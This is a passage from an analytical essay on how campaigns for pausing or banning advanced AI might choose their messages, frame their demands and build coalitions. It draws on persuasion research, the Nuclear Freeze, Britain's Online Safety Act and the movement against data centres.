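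The pope told AI scientists in October that humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and that the world needs institutions to put ethical principles into practice (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). A campaigner could quote this in support of an international treaty, but presenting it as a call for a pause would mislead people.

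Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment suggests what to expect. Nan Li and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, surveyed Americans before and after its publication and found no broad increase in concern about climate change. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it tended to find the pope less credible on the subject. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities reported a more positive result, with 35 per cent of American Catholics saying Francis had influenced their views. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, so the before-and-after surveys deserve more weight.

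Leo has an easier task in one respect, because fewer Catholics see AI as a party issue. That could change if Republicans adopt President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down. Conservative Catholics would then have to choose between their party and the pope, as they did over climate change.

### How much targeting adds

Even if some messages suit some groups better, a campaign needs to know how much persuasion it would lose by giving everyone the single best message. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, measured this for two American policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. They tested a set of advertisements on one sample, used machine learning to predict which would work best on which people, and tested those predictions on new participants.

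On average, targeting was at least 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives, which included showing everyone the advertisement that had tested best. If that advertisement moved opinion by 3 points, targeting with a 70 per cent advantage would move it by about 5. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies, and on the other a campaign could have used a single message with little loss. Matching people on several characteristics worked no better than matching them on one, so a campaign that targets may need very little personal data.

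AI can write a separate argument for each person at little cost. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor political messages to readers' characteristics and found that these were not clearly more persuasive than its untailored messages. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models. Telling the model about the person shifted that person's views by less than one additional percentage point on average. Training the models to persuade, or instructing them to pack their answers with information, had a larger effect. The most persuasive models also made more false claims, so a campaign that used these methods would have to check every fact.

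In the UK AI Compass, the Copyright message scored 75.4 with the whole sample. By a rough calculation, giving each mindset its favourite message instead would have raised the average to about 76.4. Most of that gain comes from giving the Innovation message to the Market Optimists, who make up 16.3 per cent of the public and preferred it to Copyright by 5.2 points (5.2 × 0.163 ≈ 0.8). A campaign for a pause is unlikely to want to promise faster growth from AI. If it used only the other four messages, tailoring would add about 0.2 points.

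These are ratings of persuasiveness, so they don't show how many people would change their minds. Stone also had only five messages to choose from, and a message written for Market Optimists or the Uncertain Middle might do better. But a campaign with little money would probably gain more by finding one better message than by sorting the public into six groups.

### When the wrong person gets the message

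In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner tested how voters respond when political candidates promise to stand up for a particular group. Members of the group rarely preferred this to a general promise, and people outside the group rated the candidate lower, by enough to cancel the gains from targeting. The penalty may be smaller for a campaign about AI, because voters may fear losing out when a candidate courts another group, whereas a nurse loses nothing when a leaflet supports artists' rights.

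An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how accurate targeting has to be. Suppose that a matched message gains 6 points of support, a mismatched one loses 5, and a general message gains 3 with everybody. If the campaign classifies a share p of people correctly, targeting beats the general message when:

6p − 5(1 − p) > 3

This simplifies to 11p > 8, so the campaign has to classify more than about 73 per cent of people correctly. At 80 per cent, targeting gains 3.8 points, slightly more than the general message. At 70 per cent it gains only 2.7 points, and the campaign would do better to send everyone the general message.

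The Compass scores give a similar threshold. Suppose a campaign for lighter regulation sends the Innovation message to people it identifies as Market Optimists and the Copyright message to everyone else. Market Optimists rate Innovation 5.2 points higher than Copyright, but people in the other five mindsets rate it about 11 points lower on average. If the people the campaign misidentifies are spread evenly across those five mindsets, sending Innovation instead of Copyright raises the average rating only when more than about 68 per cent of the recipients are Market Optimists.

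That would be hard to achieve outside a survey. Stone identified the mindsets by asking people what they thought about AI, whereas a campaign usually knows only things like age, sex and postcode. Two-thirds of Market Optimists are men, but if the campaign sent Innovation to every man in Britain, only about 22 per cent of the recipients would be Market Optimists. Groups that people join, such as unions or parishes, are much easier to find.

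Small changes in wording can also divide an audience. Diffusion asked people how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI, and for a random third of them added "before China does". Among people who had voted for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, the share calling it very or extremely important was 70 per cent with the addition and 50 per cent without. Among Green voters it was 31 per cent with the addition and 39 without. Only about 55 Green voters saw each version, so their drop could easily be chance. Still, a campaigner who tells Reform voters that a treaty is needed to restrain China should not assume that Greens will like the same argument. (A chart in Stone labels this as a question about regulating AI, so campaigners should take care when citing it.)

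### When the versions become public

A mailing-list mistake can send a leaflet to the wrong person, but a journalist can show every version to everyone. Suppose the campaign in the illustrative example classifies 90 per cent of people correctly, which puts it 1.9 points ahead of the general message. If there is a one-in-five chance that someone publishes its leaflets side by side, and this would reduce support by 10 points, the expected loss is 2 points, slightly more than the campaign's advantage.

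The leaflets could differ in emphasis without doing much harm, as long as they did not contradict each other. If the campaign told unions that a pause would stop employers from automating work, and told employers that it would not, readers would conclude that the campaign was lying to one group or the other.

Honesty matters even if nobody compares the leaflets written for different groups. Most people have several reasons for what they believe, and choosing which true reason to stress is an ordinary part of conversation. A campaigner who fears extinction can talk to writers about copyright if he also thinks AI companies have treated them unfairly. But if he sees nothing wrong with training AI on copyrighted books and says otherwise because the argument tests well, he is giving a reason he doesn't believe.

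Moral reframing comes close to this line because it uses values the speaker may not share. A secular campaigner can honestly tell a Catholic audience that their Church's teaching on human dignity gives them a reason to want limits on AI, as long as she thinks the argument follows from the teaching. She can't pretend to be a believer, but she can invite a Catholic to make the case instead.

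## Choosing the demand: pause, ban or safety standards

A campaign can give different groups different reasons for a pause, but it has to make the same demand to all of them. The demand may be a single word on a placard, such as "pause" or "ban". People who sign a petition or back a bill agree to a longer text, and four texts in circulation in 2026 would stop quite different things.

### Four texts

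The most detailed version of PauseAI's proposal, from October 2024, would require a guarantee of safety before companies could train any general-purpose system that had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, or was likely to outperform GPT-4. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and new releases. PauseAI concedes that making AI safe may be impossible, in which case it would never allow such training. The "temporary pause" it requested in a February 2025 version could therefore be permanent.

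PauseAI also wants strong democratic control over any superintelligence, even a safe one. In *Pause World*, Holly Elmore suggests a body like the United Nations could oversee the treaty. She thinks even an agreement between the United States and China alone would represent more of humanity than the present race does.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is one sentence long. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", but it doesn't define superintelligence, limit computing power or name anyone to judge whether those two conditions have been met. A company could keep training larger models as long as nobody agreed they were superintelligent.

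Even the signatories disagree about what the statement demands. The Decoder quotes Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, who says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. When the statement had just over 50,000 signatories, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The total had reached 108,738 by the time PauseAI published *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, which describes the statement's request as closely aligned with PauseAI's own.

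Sanders and Casar put a ban and a pause into the same bill. As Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban AI that beats humans at most cognitive tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about twice that many operations in 2022, so the pause would cover the successors of every leading model. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

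The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says that any one of these characteristics makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The list also includes the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors' press release said today's models have. If Reason is right, campaigners can't honestly assure people who use chatbots every day that the bill concerns only future systems.

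*AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) is a petition to the European Union that WeMove Europe, a campaign network with more than 700,000 members, published in August with PauseAI as a partner. It never mentions extinction. It opens with an AI system built by Meta that hacked a real company, and calls for a temporary pause on dangerous systems until their makers can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. Under a later clause, the pause would last until governments have drafted a global treaty, which could happen earlier or later. The petition also asks for stronger data protection and for companies to be legally responsible for harm. Someone could sign for either of those demands and hardly notice the pause, so a politician might reasonably doubt how many signatories want one.

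| Demand | What would stop | When it could resume | Who could sign without fearing extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI's proposal | Training of the most powerful general-purpose AI | When an international agency accepts that it is safe and under democratic control | People who want a public say over the pace of AI |
| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public buy-in, with no named judge | People worried about jobs, civil liberties or human dignity |
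| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and its "precursors" for good; other advanced AI for a time | The ban, if Congress repeals it; the pause, when the new department has set rules | People who want a regulator in place first |
| WeMove Europe's petition | Dangerous systems and the most powerful AI | When evaluators are satisfied, or governments have drafted a treaty | People angry about data, hacking or the power of billionaires |

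People can sign any of the four without believing that AI could kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists economic displacement and loss of freedom ahead of extinction among its reasons. A halt would delay mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so people can support one without expecting machines to take control.

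### The case for a short, strong demand

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement can't rally behind a hedged list of policies and needs "one clear, defensible demand". They treat the pause as an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. Volunteers can repeat a short demand without training, and outsiders can more easily check whether a company has obeyed it. Judging whether a safety report is adequate takes much more expertise than seeing that a company has released a more powerful model. A halt also gives lobbyists fewer clauses to weaken than a bill like SB 1047 did.

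A demand can be too short if it leaves out the conditions for ending the pause. A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible* argues that any case for a pause should include conditions for resuming, and doubts that research on controlling AI has a well-defined end point. If campaigners don't state the conditions, opponents can describe the pause as permanent. The superintelligence statement fits two conditions into one sentence, but someone still has to decide when they have been met.

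The campaign has already lost a possible ally by seeking a ban rather than a pause. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, had no objection when Sanders called online for an immediate global pause, and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because it contains a permanent ban that only Congress could undo. He also thinks a US-only ban would leave the country behind, and that the bill neglects AI's current harms. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but also wanted "a more measured approach".

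Softer wording would not win over every critic. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026), a statement from a technology think tank, objects to losing the medical and economic benefits of AI, and a pause would delay those benefits too. Campaigners therefore have to ask which critics would join them if the demand changed. Marcus has said in writing what he would accept.

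### Standards that amount to a pause

The case for demanding specific safeguards is that more people agree with them. Likely voters preferred safety standards to a temporary ban, and the conservative and liberal focus groups supported every rule they heard. Supporters of this approach also expect quicker results, although Fortune notes that Congress has struggled to agree even on AI rules much less sweeping than the Sanders–Casar bill.

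Marcus would replace the permanent ban with wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. This wording would still allow less capable systems and narrow tools, but developers could build more powerful systems only if they showed "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had them under control. If no developer could show this, the standard would have the same effect as a pause on those more powerful systems.

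Campaigners who ask for "safety standards" can mean opposite things about what a company may do while a regulator is deciding. Ordinary product rules allow the company to carry on until the regulator finds fault, whereas Aguirre's rule requires it to wait until the regulator is satisfied. If a decision takes two years, the company can train new models throughout that time under ordinary rules but can't train any under Aguirre's.

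The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a conditional pause: governments would sign a treaty now, and the pause would begin if their AI safety institutes found that the risks had become unacceptable. Countries that disagree about the danger could still sign, because they would only be agreeing on who decides when to pause. But development would continue in the meantime, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby the institutes.

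A strong demand can also sound moderate if the companies have already promised to meet it, because a voter who dislikes bans may still think that companies should keep their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if it could not make its systems safe, along with similar promises from Meta and Anthropic.

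Casar later suggested a narrower demand that is just as short, posting "Ban RSI" in November. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He thinks a "skinny bill" on this alone might win over some Republicans. But the original bill never defines recursive self-improvement, as Reason notes. AI already does a large share of the work at leading laboratories, so legislators would have to decide how much AI help to allow.

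### "Ban", "pause" and "not until"

No published experiment seems to have tested the same AI policy on randomly chosen groups under the names "pause", "ban", "slow down" and "standards". Comparing separate polls gives a rough idea of how much the name matters. PauseAI cites surveys in which 64 and 69 per cent of Americans supported a pause, and 63 per cent chose a "temporary ban" in an AI Policy Institute poll where the alternative was no regulation. The pollsters, dates and alternatives differed, but nothing here suggests that the word "ban" reduces support by much. Support for the ban fell far more when the alternative was safety standards.

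Older research shows that a harsh verb can lower support. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62 per cent of people said the government should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent of a similar group said it should forbid them, although the two policies are the same. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the effect again in the 1970s. Bregje Holleman later concluded that both wordings measure the same opinion and that people hesitate to say yes to an extreme word. By analogy, "companies should not be allowed to build superintelligence until it is safe" may poll better than "ban superintelligence", but a campaign that switched to the milder wording might not gain any supporters.

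An experiment on AI would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d between two wordings when support is near half, a researcher needs about this many people per group:

n ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d²

Reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take 1,600 people per wording, or 6,400 for all four. With a typical poll of 1,000 people split four ways, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. They would also have to describe the same policy in every wording, since people may otherwise take "slow down" to mean a milder rule.

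### The Nuclear Freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is the best-known test of a short demand. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Few voters could follow the ceilings on launchers and warheads that earlier arms control had set, but anyone could explain a freeze. That November, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved the freeze, which won in many towns that also chose Ronald Reagan for president. About a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, and nine of the ten states that voted on the freeze that year approved it.

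Congress was harder to win over. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a more modest one supporting Reagan's own arms-reduction talks.

The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, after adding an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. Three weeks later it voted by 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Since only 186 members opposed the missile and about ten didn't vote, at least 80 of the freeze's supporters must have voted for the missile too. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, and the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe the following month.

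Later policy went partly in the direction the campaign wanted, though the superpowers never agreed to the freeze Forsberg had proposed. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, and Congress halted American nuclear tests in 1992. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for the change in Reagan's policy, while others credit Gorbachev. The sociologist David Meyer argued that politicians took over the freeze and removed its substance.

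The nuclear freeze campaign supports da Rui and Fournes's view that a simple demand can spread quickly, but it counts against the idea that such a demand is hard to weaken. Politicians could endorse a freeze in general and then approve each new weapon. An MP can likewise sign a statement against superintelligence and then approve each new AI project, so a vote on a particular training limit would be a better test of support. Freeze campaigners also faced the objection that the Soviet Union would cheat, and support fell sharply when pollsters mentioned it. Casar has heard a similar objection from people who oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

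### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act began with a narrower concern, children's safety on social media. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father, Ian Russell, and the children's charity NSPCC pressed for a law making platforms responsible for protecting children. The government published its plans in 2019, and the Act became law in October 2023.

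By then the Act covered terrorism, fraud and intimate images shared without consent, as well as harm to children. The regulator, Ofcom, estimates that more than 100,000 services fall under it, and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Ministers had chosen to give platforms a general duty to assess and reduce risks. Once that duty was in the plans, groups concerned about other harms could ask to extend it instead of arguing for a new regulator.

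A wider law also drew more opposition. Ministers dropped its rules on legal but harmful material for adults in 2022, after objections about free speech. When age checks began in July 2025, more than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Online Safety Act.

A similar law on AI could start with chatbots and children and later extend to hacking, weapons and loss of control. But while the Online Safety Act grew to cover more harms and more companies, it never required platforms to stop developing new products until they had proved them safe. It also became law about six years after Molly's death, and campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years may not have that long.

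In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to ban under-16s from social media, a much stronger measure than the Act. The NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation, which Molly's family had set up, opposed a blanket ban and wanted better regulation of the platforms. Groups that have spent years on a set of standards may understandably prefer to improve them. But the Act also made a ban easier to propose and enforce, because it had given Britain a regulator and a system of age checks.

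### Stepping stones and substitutes

Experiments on climate policy suggest why a modest measure can weaken support for a strong one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported in 2019 that people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a cheap, mild measure that enrolled households in green energy unless they opted out. The researchers thought the mild measure gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. The effect disappeared when they explained how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, though people still supported the mild measure.

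A campaign could use this approach by supporting compulsory incident reports while explaining that they are made after the harm has happened. It would also have to explain the downsides of a pause, including what would happen to the AI tools people already use.

Some modest measures are easier to tighten into a pause than others. In December 2026 Josh Becker, a California state senator, introduced a bill that would slow AI research without stopping it. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on research and development. Those developers also could not use a model to automate that research for a set period after changing it. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it partly because it would leave more time to arrange a lasting slowdown. Legislators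 could later come close to a pause by lowering the cap, for example from 50 per cent to 5. Requiring more frequent safety reports would not have the same effect, because a company could file them and still train any model it liked.

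## Forming coalitions with people who oppose AI for other reasons

People can back the same law for different reasons. In a well-known example from 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers in parts of the American South both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition. Neither group had to persuade the other, but they would probably not have joined a wider campaign against drinking together, because the bootleggers made their money from it.

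### What allies can do together

Allies in a campaign against AI may agree on their reasons, on a demand or only on an opponent. Groups with the same reasons can do the most together. PauseAI and ControlAI both fear extinction, so they could replace one demand with a better one and remain allies. Either could also answer a journalist's question without contradicting the other. But few organisations outside AI safety treat extinction as their main concern.

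Groups need only share a demand to back the same petition, bill or ballot measure. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in 2026, wants a treaty on AI between the United States and China. Its members include a university group interested in effective charity, the Pitt Democrats and two trade unions with about 1,000 members each. A student who fears extinction and a union member who fears unemployment can send their senator the same letter. Their alliance may end if the senator offers the union something else, such as protection against layoffs.

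People who share only an opponent can still hold a rally together or block a bill the opponent wants. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, appeared on the same stage in Washington on 15 September 2026, at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that both attacked the power of the technology industry. But a president would find it hard to do what both men wanted. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology.

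Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The assembly may have helped persuade her, but Coxon's resignation letter was already pressuring senators that month.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The assembly built on a declaration that many of the same people had already agreed on. In January 2026 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives and progressive organisers. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that the coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and gathered in New Orleans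 to ratify it. FLI published it on 4 March.

FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed an earlier set of principles that FLI drew up in 2017. Emilia Javorsky, a director at FLI, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. Without them, the guests agreed quickly. Even the least popular position won 94 per cent approval, with only about five people withholding their support. But FLI had chosen the guests, so the vote is little evidence of what anyone else thinks.

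*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 33 principles under five headings. One repeats the demand of the superintelligence statement almost word for word. Others would forbid AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown, and would require an independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control. The word "extinction" does not appear. Most of the remaining principles concern children, privacy, monopolies, legal liability and whether AI can have the rights of a person.

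This breadth let each group sign for its own reasons. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped with the drafting after months of conversations with Tegmark. Her union had already written its own rules for AI in schools. She told Nguyen that teachers could press for child safety on their own, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if several unions, religious organisations and some conservatives joined them. Michael Toscano, of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, objects to what he calls a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and their families. Parents RISE! could sign for the principles against chatbots that manipulate children or make users more likely to consider suicide, and AI safety groups got the clause on superintelligence.

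That clause probably loses the coalition little public support. In FLI's poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone proves it safe, while 73 per cent wanted to protect children from manipulative AI.

A signature on such a long list is weak evidence of support for any one item. The signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and only FLI's name is on the preamble, which describes a race to replace humans. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to America's largest union federation, added a statement with eight demands of its own. These include collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research, but none would stop a company from training a model. FLI at first listed the federation itself as a signatory, and Nguyen later published a correction.

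The list of signatories on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* website has since grown to 908 individuals and 313 organisations. They include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, who in November 2025 announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He also opposes treating AI as a person, so he had at least one other reason to sign.

Some of the joint work since March has had little to do with superintelligence. Days after publishing the declaration, FLI announced a partnership with agencies in Republican-led Florida to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a later alliance of more than 50 organisations that Anthony Aguirre of FLI helped to found, plans to design its own "safe, open, and fair" AI systems. Some of its members may want access to models that a pause would delay.

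Other campaigners use the declaration mainly to attack an opponent. Ekō, an online campaign network, opens its petition for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* by attacking Musk and Altman, then turns to surveillance, propaganda and healthcare bills. FLI itself planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. As a charity it can't endorse candidates, so other groups have to persuade people to vote for those who support the declaration.

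### The campaign against data centres

Opponents of data centres agree on stopping their construction, a much more definite goal than 33 principles, and they have often succeeded. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) cites an estimate that local opposition stalled or defeated projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. In 2026, Seattle became the largest American city with a moratorium. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reports that early results in June pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people.

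New York was the first state to act. According to Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, the legislature passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own. On 14 July she signed an executive order blocking new "hyperscale" data centres, which house thousands of servers. Law360's *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order* explains that the order works by pausing environmental permits for these projects.

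On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against development in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain projects. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 27 of the measures that passed limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial bans. In the other 13 contests, voters presumably rejected proposals that would have helped developers.

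Towns are more likely to hold such votes if opponents have already organised, so a score of 40 out of 41 probably overstates the hostility elsewhere. But opposition does extend beyond those towns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

#### Who opposes them and why

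In rural America, the campaign against data centers has united conservative farmers and ranchers with left-leaning environmental groups. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) describes the reaction to Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building in New Mexico. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged the state's permits for wells to supply it. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer who comes from a family of pecan farmers and ran for the county commission as a Republican, said farmers and ranchers feared for their water rights.

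Joe Allen, who attended the New Orleans meeting, is a fellow of Humans First, a right-wing non-profit. The group called a national day of protest on 18 July, aimed at 120 projects in 37 states. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes the gathering in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where a visiting journalist thought the protesters looked mostly left-wing. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that a Humans First meeting in New York drew about 75 people, from Trump supporters to progressive environmentalists.

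Many of the organisers learned their skills in older campaigns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres for years. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) profiles Saul Levin, a former campaigns director for the Green New Deal Network, a climate coalition that closed at the end of 2025. Levin set up a group chat for data centre opponents that now has about 350 members.

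People who oppose data centers mostly have local motives. King (2026) reports in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* that Hochul mentioned electricity bills, water and noise. Ranchers worry about drought and shrinking farmland, and climate groups worry about the gas-fired power stations that supply the data centers. Someone can hold all these objections without caring what AI systems a company trains there.

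Trade unions are divided. Levy reports that construction unions are growing quickly because of data centres, and that their members often attend council meetings to defend projects. A pause campaign could therefore have teachers' support on superintelligence but face opposition from electricians over data centre construction.

### Whether pause advocates should join

One argument for joining the opponents of data centres is that companies need enormous computing power to train the most capable models, so fewer data centres should mean slower progress. Another is that the opponents are organised, which da Rui and Fournes consider the main thing a pause lacks. These opponents know their councillors, turn up to meetings and have won before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety advocates, after years of trying to persuade elite institutions, saw an opportunity in the surge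 of discontent with AI companies. Sanders connected the two causes in December 2025, when he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI.

How much blocking a project slows AI depends on where the company builds instead. Suppose, purely for illustration, that computing power doubles every 12 months and that local opposition removes a share *f* of it. Companies would then reach any given level of computing power late by:

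delay in months = 12 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))

Removing 20 per cent of computing capacity would cause a delay of about four months. If three-quarters of the blocked capacity moved elsewhere, the loss would be 5 per cent and the delay less than a month. Opponents would have to remove half of all capacity permanently to cause a one-year delay. These figures may overstate the delay, because a company short of computing power could protect its largest training runs by serving fewer customers.

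Opponents stalled or defeated $150 billion of data centre projects in 2025, though some of these will probably go ahead later. By comparison, Levy reports that five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026 alone. A pause advocate might still value a delay of a few months, but projects that move abroad could make a treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors would need the cooperation of more governments.

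A moratorium on data centres can also end without any limits on AI training. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) explains that the state will use the year to write rules protecting its environment and electricity grid. A company might satisfy such rules by building its own clean power supply and recycling its water. That would give residents what they wanted while leaving the company free to train any model it liked. Several governors are already pursuing similar conditions, such as making data centres pay for their own electricity.

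#### Disputed environmental claims

Joining the campaign may also mean working with people whose claims a pause advocate doubts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, less than a thousandth of what irrigation consumes in a year. But a national total can hide a local shortage, and estimates depend heavily on which uses of water they include. Campaign against Climate Change's *AI and datacentres* (2026) discusses a planned site in Northumberland whose developer estimated only the water for cooling. Including the water needed to generate the site's electricity would make the figure about 50 times higher.

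An advocate who repeats a doubtful figure gives opponents an easy way to discredit everything else the advocate says. But correcting neighbours at a public meeting can sound condescending, as though only experts were entitled to object. It is safer to support complaints the advocate also believes, such as that a company has ignored the people who will live beside its building.

Some environmental groups would not want a pause. *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (Low, 2026) draws on interviews with staff at environmental groups and on eight of the groups' reports and briefings. WWF's Swedish branch had published one on how AI could help the green transition, and a branch of Friends of the Earth had worked on principles for using AI in campaigns. The groups often used the word "justice" to connect digital rights,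 energy and climate. Those building alliances wanted pragmatic compromise and did not expect consensus.

Pragmatic compromise would also suit a PauseAI chapter. Its volunteers could help residents collect signatures for a moratorium, explain openly why they care, and ask for ten minutes at a meeting to talk about superintelligence. They would meet people who would never have come to a meeting about extinction. However, they should not count the residents as supporters of a pause, and they may lose some of their own supporters over the partnership.

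### Marches and petitions

PauseAI has some experience of working with people who have other complaints about AI. It organised its London march of 28 February 2026 with Pull the Plug, which wants democratic oversight of AI but does not ask for a pause. The two groups agreed on which companies to march against, and that was enough for them to hold one march together. British campaigners against data centres held protests the same weekend, and Campaign against Climate Change advertised both those protests and the march.

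Marching takes much longer than signing a petition, so it is fairer to compare the London march with other marches, and the Pennsylvania petition against a data centre with other petitions. Sloan (2026) joined a march against the AI companies in San Francisco in July and estimated the crowd to be in the low hundreds. The New Republic counted dozens of people in Kenilworth.

| Action | Target | People |
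| --- | --- | --- |
| March in London, February 2026 | AI companies | About 300 |
| March in San Francisco, July 2026 | AI companies | Low hundreds |
| Protest in Kenilworth, July 2026 | Data centres | Dozens |
| Petition in a Pennsylvania town | One data centre | More than 1,800 |
| Superintelligence statement | Superintelligence | 108,738 |

By this comparison, campaigners against superintelligence did better at both. Opponents of data centres had the advantage of being close to the decision. Kenilworth was one of many protests that day, and if each of the 120 projects had drawn 50 protesters, the total would have been 6,000. In a small town, 1,800 signatures may represent a large share of the people who elect the council. The 108,738 signatories of the superintelligence statement are scattered across the world. Even if they all lived in Britain, there would be only about 167 in each of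 the 650 parliamentary constituencies.

Opponents of data centres lose some of this advantage when they seek a statewide law. Campaigners in Ohio wanted a vote on banning all new data centres that need 25 megawatts or more. According to MultiState (2026), which tracks state legislation, they needed 413,488 valid signatures. That is nearly four times as many as the superintelligence statement has collected worldwide. A pause campaign faces this difficulty from the start, because no town council can stop a company from training a model somewhere else.

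### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

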